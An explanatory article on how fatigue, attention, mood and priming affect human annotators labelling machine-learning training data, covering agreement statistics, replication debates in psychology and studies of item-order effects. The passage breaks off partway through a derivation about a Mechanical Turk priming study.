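# How fatigue, attention, mood and priming affect the labels people give for training machine-learning models

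## How people label data and how the quality of labels is measured

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching labels to texts, images or other material so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A label may be a category (this tweet is negative), a number (this comment scores 70 out of 100 for hostility) or a choice (the first of two chatbot answers is better). Developers train a model on the labelled examples, and the model then predicts labels for unlabelled material. The person who assigns a label is called an annotator, and each piece of material to be labelled is called an item.

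Annotators often label data for hours at a stretch, and fatigue, attention, mood and priming can affect their labels. Fatigue is a decline in performance or effort caused by continued work. Attention is the share of a person's mental effort that goes to the current item. Mood is a background emotional state, such as gloom or cheerfulness, that may have nothing to do with the item. Priming occurs when something a person saw or did earlier influences how they perceive or judge a later item. How much any of these harms a dataset depends on how the project combines its labels and on what counts as a good label.

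### A labelling job from start to finish

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, led from the University of Pretoria, that followed the usual steps for labelling data. The researchers collected 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a Bantu language with about eight million speakers, to label by the feeling each one expressed. The five options were positive, negative, neutral, mixed, and indeterminate, which was for tweets that made no sense or could not be classified. Three students of African languages, all native speakers, practised on 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements between rounds. They then labelled seven batches of 500 tweets, a batch being a set of items that an annotator receives as one piece of work. Each student labelled every tweet without seeing the others' answers, and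 the software recorded the time of each label.

Each tweet then had three labels, but a model needs one. The team used the label that at least two of the three students had chosen. It discarded tweets with three different labels, along with the few mixed and indeterminate ones, and used the remaining 3,454 to train and test models. Projects that collect numerical ratings usually take the mean instead.

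*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reviews the research, found that few of the choices in setting up a labeling job have an established best practice. Every annotator reads the same written guidelines, so a badly chosen example can bias all of their labels. A longer list of labels captures more detail but is more tiring to use. A "don't know" button spares annotators from forcing a label onto an item that fits none, but it also lets them skip items that take effort. Some researchers find that labeling a new item is more useful than adding another label to an old one, and others find the reverse.

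### Who the annotators are and what sets their pace

Crowd workers, student assistants, company employees, researchers and experts such as doctors do most of the annotation. Crowd workers pick small tasks on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and the client usually sets the price in advance.

Data workers' pay ranges from about a dollar to several hundred dollars an hour. Raymond (2026) surveyed data workers in Egypt, who earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms for 12.3 hours a week, or roughly $1.10 an hour. Three in four depended on platform work to pay their bills. The median wage was $15 an hour in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA, a tech workers' union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, according to PYMNTS's *Your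 Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. Pay for similar work also varies widely between platforms. In *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, advertised rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour on 4 December 2026, though actual earnings may differ.

Employers often set time limits as well as pay. In the US survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an estimated time per task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five minutes to check videos that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks to appear, and only 30% of respondents were paid for waiting. The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so it may over-represent dissatisfied workers,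 but the conditions it describes give workers a reason to rush.

The form of payment has a similar effect. Paying per item encourages people to work fast, while paying per hour encourages them to work slowly but not necessarily carefully. Higher pay does not seem to fix this. Several studies that Beck reviews found that it increased the amount of work people did but not necessarily its quality, and results on performance bonuses are mixed.

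### Three measures of quality

One rater at the contractor GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company expected 97% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of an annotator's labels that match the gold labels, which are labels that a project treats as correct, usually because experts set them. Where gold labels exist, this is the most direct measure of quality. They are scarce because clients who pay for annotation do not already have the right answers. Experts also make mistakes, and a project that takes their labels as correct has no way to detect those mistakes.

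Most projects therefore fall back on inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Raw percentages flatter a project, because people who label at random will sometimes coincide. The usual remedy is a statistic called kappa, whose general form Klein sets out in a paper on agreement coefficients:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

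Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, sort 100 comments into hostile and not hostile.

| | Ben: hostile | Ben: not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: hostile | 10 | 5 |
| Ana: not hostile | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 comments, so observed agreement is 0.90. The psychologist Jacob Cohen estimated chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. Ana and Ben each say "hostile" 15% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the comments. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

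In 2005, Justus Randolph proposed a simpler rule, which sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of available labels. With two labels that is 0.5, and the same 90 matches give (0.90 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. Fleiss's kappa, a widely used version for several annotators, estimates chance agreement from the labels people actually gave. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, Randolph's kappa is never lower than Fleiss's.

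The formula used to measure agreement can affect how good a project's labels appear. Abdulmumin and colleagues report a Randolph's kappa of 0.76 for their Setswana tweets, just above the 0.75 that Randolph's convention labels "excellent". The formula sets chance agreement at 0.2 for five labels, which implies a raw agreement of about 81%. But the students hardly used two of the five labels. If the scheme had offered only positive, negative and neutral, the same raw agreement would have produced a kappa of about 0.71, one grade lower in that convention.

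Intra-annotator agreement is how often an annotator gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported it. They then had 16 crowd workers label 50 items in each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. The workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's labels 66.7% of the time, so individual inconsistency may account for a fair part of the apparent disagreement between people. Earlier annotators had already disagreed on these items, and agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

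When people label the same item twice to check their consistency, they repeat the first label from memory if the gap is too short. Two studies that varied the gap found that people were less consistent when it was longer.

Relabelling works even where no gold label could exist. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named each segment's function, in three rounds held five weeks to ten months apart. The expert divided the texts in similar places each time (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73) but named the functions quite differently (0.17 to 0.29), despite having invented the naming scheme. The study covers only one reader on an unusual task, but it suggests that an annotator can be consistent on one part of a job and inconsistent on another.

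### Why agreement is not accuracy

If 12 of the 80 comments that Ana and Ben both labeled harmless contain insults in slang neither of them knows, their agreement is still 90% and their kappa stays the same. Each annotator's accuracy would then be 83%, if each is right about half of the ten comments they disagree on. In a more extreme case, two bored annotators click "not hostile" on everything, so they agree perfectly and Randolph's kappa is 1.

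Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) argue in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that agreement scores measure the consistency of annotators, not the quality of the data. A majority vote can also discard a correct answer that only a few people saw. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a project on arguments with unstated parts. In the last round of training, two of the three annotators reached a kappa of 0.746 with each other. The team then excluded one of those two after a review found inconsistent work and systematic errors in every phase.

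Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to skill. Some projects show annotators a suggested label to confirm or reject. People accept such suggestions too readily, and Beck warns that because everyone sees the same one, agreement may rise whether or not the suggestion is right.

A little arithmetic shows what is going on. Write each annotator's label as a sum:

label = truth + shared error + individual error

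Shared error pushes many annotators' labels in the same direction. Individual error differs from person to person and is as likely to be too high as too low. Subtracting one annotator's label from another's cancels both the true value and the shared error, so comparing annotators can detect only individual error.

Averaging also fails to remove errors that all annotators share. Suppose the true hostility of a comment is 60 out of 100. Every annotator has just read a much nastier comment, which lowers all their ratings by 8 points. Each annotator also has an individual error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 12 points. If the individual errors are independent, averaging n annotators divides their typical size by the square root of n but does not reduce the shared 8-point error. The typical total error is therefore √(8² + 12²/n) points.

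| Annotators averaged | Shared error | Individual error left in the mean | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 1.2 | 8.1 |

Going from one annotator to sixteen removes about 40% of the error. Adding another 84 reduces the error by less than half a point, and the mean settles at an incorrect value of 52.

Adding annotators to a majority vote can make the result less accurate when they share an error. If each annotator has an independent 80% chance of being right on a two-label item, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine 98%. If a shared error cuts each person's chance to 40%, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%.

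Whether an influence causes shared or individual error depends partly on the order in which annotators see the items. If all annotators see them in the same order, everyone reads the mild comment right after the nasty one, and everyone is tired for the same last hundred items. If each annotator gets a different random order, these influences affect different items for different people, and much of their effect averages out. Shuffling doesn't remove a general drift, such as everyone growing more lenient over time, because the drift lowers the ratings of all items a little.

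Ordinary model testing will not reveal a shared error either. Developers usually test a model on a held-back part of the same labelled data, and if that part contains the same mistake, reproducing the mistake counts as a correct answer.

### When no single label is correct

These calculations assume that each item has a correct label, which is reasonable for some tasks. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, contrast part-of-speech tagging, where linguistic rules mostly determine whether a word is a noun or a verb, with judging whether a comment is toxic or which of two answers is better. People would still disagree on these judgments if they took more care. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that come from genuine disagreement, subjectivity or items with more than one plausible answer,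 and argued that developers should keep this information instead of removing it by voting.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) concerns a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. As a quality check, the study included 12 items on which earlier annotators had been unanimous, and the new annotators differed even on items of this kind. In 83% of responses they chose a single label although they could have chosen several, so most of the variation was between people who were each fairly sure. Among the Setswana tweets, the most common disagreement by far was between negative and neutral, and Abdulmumin and colleagues attributed much of it to ironic and indirect political talk that supports both readings.

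Some variation in labels isn't meaningful and only reflects vague instructions. Zhu and Rzeszotarski imagine researchers who tell people only to label what would "represent a good output from a chatbot". The labels would vary widely, and the researchers would be at fault.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate the cases by measuring both agreement between annotators and each annotator's consistency over time. If annotators differ from one another but each stays consistent, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it is more likely ambiguous, difficult or carelessly labelled. The idea is sensible, but their experiment did not confirm it. Two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they barely agreed with each other, and their final sorting did not predict the agreement scores. Consistency is also weak evidence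 of quality, since an annotator who misreads sarcasm the same way every time will be perfectly consistent.

The effects of fatigue, mood and priming can be measured without knowing the correct label. For example, researchers could randomly split annotators into two groups and show both groups a joke that only some people find offensive. One group would see it after a run of vicious insults, the other after small talk. If the first group rates the joke as less offensive on average, by more than chance would explain, the earlier items have changed the ratings. For practical purposes, that difference is an error, even if nobody can say what the right rating would be.

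## What laboratory psychology shows about attention, fatigue, mood and priming

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on attention, fatigue, mood and priming since the 1940s, mostly with clock hands, coloured dots and word lists. These experiments can show that an influence exists and in which direction it shifts people's judgements. They predict less reliably how large the effect will be in a labelling job, where people work at their own pace on more varied material. Some of the most famous findings also disappeared when larger teams repeated the experiments.

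### Missed signals during long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and just over a quarter in each half hour after that.

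Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research, most of which found it. Mackworth reduced or removed it with a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on the watcher's performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

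A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or may have started to demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity falls when people confuse signals with non-signals more often, and the criterion rises when they become more reluctant to say yes.

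Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion during a watch. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. Someone who is daydreaming produces neither hits nor false alarms, and in the formulas this looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The difference matters in practice because a rest may help a daydreamer but won't necessarily make an overly cautious person less cautious.

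Mackworth's double jumps also vanished in an instant, whereas a tweet stays on the screen until the annotator answers, so an annotator who notices a lapse in concentration can read it again. His results therefore apply most directly to jobs such as marking brief events in long videos.

### Rare targets and widening categories

Even rested people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a target object. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Other teams have since found this low-prevalence effect with letters, road hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

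*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because the largest studies found the smallest shifts, which often happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished.

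A stricter criterion can make an annotator look better. Suppose a moderator with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 checks 1,000 comments, 10 of which are hostile.

| | Neutral criterion (c = 0) | Strict criterion (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments missed | 16% | 42% |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 16% | 4% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 96% |

The strict moderator misses more than twice as many hostile comments but has an overall accuracy 12 points higher, because harmless comments outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1. A project that ranks annotators by overall accuracy would reward this shift.

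Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study. How often each kind of target appears also matters. Players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

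Inattention may also contribute to missing rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for common or rare targets, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, some of what other researchers measured as caution was inattention.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to apply a label more broadly. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 21 students to judge whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The dots appeared one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. The group whose blue dots became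 rarer began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, and the other group did not.

People's idea of blue expanded as blue dots became rarer, even when they were warned of the decrease or asked to stay consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent students reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue shrank. Students who saw fewer threatening faces began to find neutral faces threatening, and students reviewing research proposals rejected more borderline ones when clearly unethical proposals became scarce. Judging faces and proposals resembles content moderation more than judging dots does.

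When targets were rare, people were too strict about what counted as one in Wolfe's experiments and too generous in Levari's. Wolfe and Levari worked together to explain the difference and found that it depends largely on feedback (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). People who are told after each answer whether they were right learn that "no" is nearly always correct, so they say it more often. Without feedback, people may start to doubt their idea of the target and broaden it.

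The widening is less reliable than the misses, though. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study of skin-lesion images, volunteers who got feedback became stricter when disease was rare. Those without feedback became slightly more generous, but the change could be due to chance. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells also became stricter with feedback and showed no reliable change without it.

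Most annotators get no feedback on individual items. If they sort borderline comments one by one, and hostile comments become rarer as the work goes on, they will most likely either gradually widen what they count as "hostile" or not change at all. If they must find something small in a long document or a crowded image, and already know that it is rare, as the mammogram readers did, the greater risk is that they will miss it. In either case annotators share the error, because the items are equally rare for all of them, and shuffling does not change that.

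### Shortcuts in long questionnaires

Survey respondents, like annotators, often answer many similar questions for little reward. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing", which means settling for something good enough, to describe how some respondents answer. Answering a question carefully takes four steps: understanding it, searching memory for relevant facts, combining them into a judgement, and matching the judgement to one of the options. In weak satisficing, people do all four steps less carefully and tend to pick the first acceptable option or agree with whatever the question states. In strong satisficing, they skip the middle two steps and answer "don't know", give every question in a list the same rating, or pick at random.

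Krosnick argued that satisficing becomes more likely as a task gets harder and as people's ability or motivation drops. Long questionnaires wear motivation down. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak tested this in a web survey in 2009 by varying the order of the question blocks, so that the same questions came early for some people and late for others. When questions came late, people answered them faster, wrote less in response to open-ended ones, and gave more uniform ratings. The questions were the same, so their position must have caused these differences.

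Satisficing predicts that annotators will more often choose whichever answer takes least effort, such as the first option in the list, the pre-filled suggestion, "neutral", or the label they gave last time. Random clicking produces errors that differ between annotators, so averaging can reduce them. Low-effort shortcuts are worse for a dataset because many tired annotators will take the same one.

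### Decision fatigue and the hungry judges

Krosnick's respondents lost the motivation to answer carefully, but a theory from the 1990s suggested that people in their position might instead lose the ability. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, which each effort uses up, and they called the result ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, hungry students who had to eat radishes while resisting fresh chocolate biscuits gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who were allowed the biscuits lasted about 19. Decision fatigue applies the same idea to choices, so that each decision leaves less mental energy for the next.

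Ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for later tasks, seemed well supported for years. A 2010 review by Martin Hagger and colleagues put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. Hagger then coordinated a replication, published in 2016, with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. Half of them did a tedious letter-spotting task that required them to hold back a habitual response, and everyone then took a test of concentration. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Supporters objected that the letter task might not have been tiring enough. Kathleen Vohs, who had published some of the early work on depletion, led a second replication in 2021, with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories and procedures that experts on the theory had helped to choose. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations,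 which was again indistinguishable from zero in the planned analysis.

These replications are strong evidence against the claim that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weakens the next effort. They do not rule out ordinary tiredness after a day of labelling, because none of the participants worked for nearly that long.

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and took two food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges chose the easier decision, which was to deny the request.

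That explanation holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that the two were unrelated, because the order depended mostly on when lawyers arrived, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing what the next case was. The severity of the crime and the prisoner's record did not vary systematically with a case's place in the order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and won far less often. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

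Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used a computer simulation to raise a subtler objection. In the original data, favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge wants lunch in six minutes and can guess from the file roughly how long the next case will take. The judge will hear a case that looks like a quick rejection and put off one that looks like a long approval. The last rulings before lunch will then be mostly rejections, even if the judge applies the same standard all day. Mind Hacks' *Rational judges, not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) notes that the graph alone therefore cannot prove that hunger or fatigue affected the judges, although the simulation does not rule out such an effect.

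The effect is also suspiciously large. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues in Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* that no psychological mechanism could plausibly produce an effect of this size. A later, unpublished study of parole found a similar but weaker pattern.

Records from other professions have the same weakness, because people may handle different kinds of cases when they are tired. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on and more opioids for back pain late in the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 forecasts, in which financial analysts forecast company earnings less accurately on days when they issued many forecasts. The patients who come in at five o'clock may be different from those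 who come in at nine, and analysts may leave the companies they know least until last.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by using data from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, on a five-point scale. Each call goes to a nurse more or less at random, so in the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift and nurses who have just arrived take calls from the same pool of patients. The tired group had worked for 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls on average. The fresh group had worked for about half an hour and handled four.

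The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate cases as more urgent, to be safe, and would more often choose their own usual rating for that type of complaint. They fixed these predictions and their analysis method before seeing the data. Across 9,648 calls, tired nurses' urgency ratings were 0.07 points higher and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Calls just before and just after a break differed slightly, opposite to the predicted direction. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

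In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this is more likely because different people call at midnight than because of decision fatigue, although the rise looks like fatigue. A trend in labels over the day could likewise come from either the labellers' fatigue or a change in the items they were given.

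This is the best single test of decision fatigue in real work, and it is strong evidence against a large, general effect. It doesn't settle whether annotators get decision fatigue, because the nurses were trained professionals with software to guide them through each call, and a mistake could harm someone. A crowd worker paid by the item has much less reason to keep trying, so satisficing is a better-supported worry than depletion.

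### Moods that leak into judgements

People tend to judge things more negatively when they are in a bad mood and more positively when they are in a good one. Psychologists call this mood-congruent judgement and have two main explanations for it. Gordon Bower proposed in 1981 that a mood brings matching memories to mind, so someone in a bad mood has more negative memories to draw on when judging. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in 1983 that people treat their feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging, so they can mistake a bad mood caused by rain for dislike of the thing itself.

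In Schwarz and Clore's telephone experiment, people reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. When the interviewer first asked about the weather, the difference disappeared, which suggests that people can discount a mood once they know where it came from. But in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction in surveys of more than a million Americans. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues repeated the classic mood experiments in nine studies and found much smaller effects than the originals had, and often none.

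If mood does shift labels, it should shift an annotator's whole session in one direction. A gloomy annotator would rate ambiguous comments as more hostile and mediocre chatbot answers as worse. Annotators' moods mostly vary independently, so averaging their labels would remove much of the error. Averaging would help less when the work itself affects everyone's mood, as when a whole team spends the morning reading threats.

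Mood might also change how carefully people work, but the findings conflict. In a 1990 experiment by Herbert Bless, Schwarz and colleagues, students heard strong or weak arguments for a proposal. Sad students found the strong arguments more convincing, while happy students were about equally convinced by both, as if they had not examined them. One interpretation is that a bad mood signals a problem and prompts closer attention. Yet in a 1997 experiment by Carlos Estrada, Alice Isen and Mark Young, doctors given a small bag of sweets to improve their mood reached the right idea about a difficult case sooner and held less firmly to their first guess.

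In 2014, Jeffrey Huntsinger, Linda Isbell and Clore tried to reconcile such results by suggesting that a good mood encourages whatever style of thinking a person is already using, whether careful or careless. This fits both experiments, but it fits so many possible results that it is hard to test. No one can yet say whether cheerful or gloomy annotators will do better work.

### Which kinds of priming replicate

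"Priming" covers several effects, and the evidence for them ranges from excellent to very poor. The best established is that people recognise a word faster if they have just seen it or a related word, as when "nurse" follows "doctor". David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt demonstrated the effect of related words in 1971, and a 2013 project that tested 768 people at four American universities found it again.

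Affective priming depends on the feelings words evoke instead of their meanings. Russell Fazio and colleagues showed in 1986 that people classify a word such as "delightful" as positive more quickly just after a pleasant word than just after an unpleasant one. The effect replicates well, but in Fazio's experiments it occurred only when the two words were a fraction of a second apart and was gone when they were a full second apart. Annotators usually take several seconds per item, so this effect may fade before they answer.

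Social priming is the claimed effect of subtle cues on complex behaviour, and its reputation has collapsed. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students who had unscrambled sentences containing words linked to old age, such as "wrinkle", walked more slowly down the corridor afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with more people and automatic timing, and found no slowing. Another famous study found that people answered about 13 percentage points more trivia questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. A replication by many laboratories in 2018 found a difference of 0.14 percentage points.

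A priming result that is especially relevant to annotation failed to replicate. In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had people unscramble sentences, most of them hostile for one group and most of them neutral for another, and then rate an ambiguous character called Donald. The first group rated Donald about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. In a replication published in 2018, with 5,610 people across 22 laboratories, the difference was 0.08 points. Many people imagine that hostile content affects a content moderator's later judgments in a similar way, but the replication found almost no effect in this form. However, the sentences came from a separate task unrelated to Donald. An annotator judges consecutive items on the same scale, so the previous item can influence the next judgment more directly.

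### How the previous item changes the next label

A simple equation describes two ways in which one item can affect the rating of the next:

rating = value of this item + k × (value of the previous item − average value)

A positive k moves the rating towards the previous item (assimilation), and a negative k moves it away (contrast). Suppose comments average 40 out of 100 for hostility and an annotator has just read one that deserves 90. The next comment's rating rises by 5 points if k = 0.1 and falls by 8 if k = −0.16.

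Experiments show that people's judgments can shift either towards or away from what they have just seen. In a 2014 study, Jason Fischer and David Whitney asked people to reproduce the tilt of one striped pattern after another, and the answers leaned towards the tilt of the patterns seen just before. Many laboratories have since found the same effect. Douglas Kenrick and Sara Gutierres reported the opposite effect, known as contrast, in 1980. Men who had been watching glamorous actresses on television rated a photograph of an ordinary woman as less attractive than other men did.

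An earlier item may pull the rating of the next one toward it or push it away, depending on how extreme the earlier item is. In experiments by Paul Herr in the 1980s, people who had been thinking about moderately hostile public figures rated an ambiguous person as more hostile. After thinking about extremely hostile ones, such as Hitler, they rated the same person as less hostile. A labeler might therefore rate a comment as ruder after reading a mildly rude one, and as less rude after reading a death threat. This rule is only a plausible guess, because Srull and Wyer's result, which used similar methods, failed to replicate.

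Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift toward a number or answer they have just seen. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, and asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. When people then estimated the share themselves, the median was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, though everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. Anchoring is among the most reliable findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project tested four versions of it on more than 6,000 people, and all four replicated strongly. In labelling, the obvious anchor is a suggested label or score on the screen.

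The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance events soon even out, so that after several heads a coin is "due" to land tails. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue looked for it in 2016 in the decisions of American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Umpires were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, even after the researchers accounted for the pitch's location.

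Of the three groups, the loan officers were the most like annotators. They were paid to review old loan files in an experiment, and the researchers controlled the order of the files. They too tended to alternate between approving and rejecting, especially when their pay depended little on being right. In all three groups, the habit was stronger after a run of identical decisions and weaker among experienced people. In a shuffled batch, one item gives no information about the next, so alternating in this way can only add mistakes.

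The table gives the error that each mechanism predicts when a borderline comment follows a clearly hostile one.

| Mechanism | What influences the annotator | Predicted error on the borderline comment |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Content of the previous comment | Rated too hostile |
| Contrast | Content of the previous comment | Rated too mild |
| Anchoring | A label or score already on view | Too close to that label or score |
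| Gambler's fallacy | The annotator's own recent labels | "Hostile" chosen too rarely |

Assimilation and contrast can both operate in the same batch and partly cancel out, so an average effect near zero does not prove that the previous item had no influence. Contrast and the gambler's fallacy are hard to tell apart because both make labels alternate, and Chen and colleagues could not fully rule out contrast in their data. One way to separate them is to take earlier comments that an annotator labeled "hostile" and compare the errors that follow a mild insult with those that follow a death threat. Contrast should produce a bigger error after the threat, while the gambler's fallacy should produce the same error after both because the annotator gave both the same label.

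## Experiments that change what annotators see beforehand

Researchers have shown randomly chosen groups of annotators different material and then compared their labels for the same items. They have tried this with pictures, faces and search results, and more recently with labels suggested by a language model. Earlier items sometimes change later labels, but most of the evidence is weaker than the papers' headlines imply. Showing annotators a suggested label for the current item has a much larger and clearer effect.

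### Five pictures of food

In *How One Microtask Affects Another*, Newell and Ruths (2016) paid 476 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 45 cents each to write five labels, in their own words, for each of ten images. The main comparison was between two groups of 119 people, one that started with five images of food and one that started with five images of dance, sport, music and similar subjects. Both groups then labelled the same five images, which showed meals from different parts of the world.

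Free-text labels have no average, so the researchers needed another way to measure how far apart the groups were. They used the total variation distance:

θ = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) is the probability that someone in the first group gives response x, q(x) is the corresponding probability for the second group, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The distance is 0 if the groups have the same distribution of responses and 1 if they have no response in common.

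Calculating θ directly from samples greatly overestimates it, because most words are rare and two samples will contain different rare words by chance. Newell and Ruths give the example of two 1,000-word samples from the same realistic distribution, where the true distance is zero but the direct calculation typically gives about 65%.

They therefore trained a classifier, a program that guesses from a person's labels which images that person saw first. If the first images made no difference, the program could do no better than a coin toss. If one group writes "curry" 75% of the time and "food" 25%, and the other group does the reverse, the distance between them is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The best guess is then the first group for "curry" and the second group for "food", which is right 75% of the time.

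The same reasoning works for any number of responses. With groups of equal size, the best possible guesser always names the group more likely to give the response, and is right ½ × Σ max(p(x), q(x)) of the time. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half their difference, so this sum comes to (1 + θ) / 2. No real classifier can beat the best possible one, which gives a lower bound on the distance:

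θ ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

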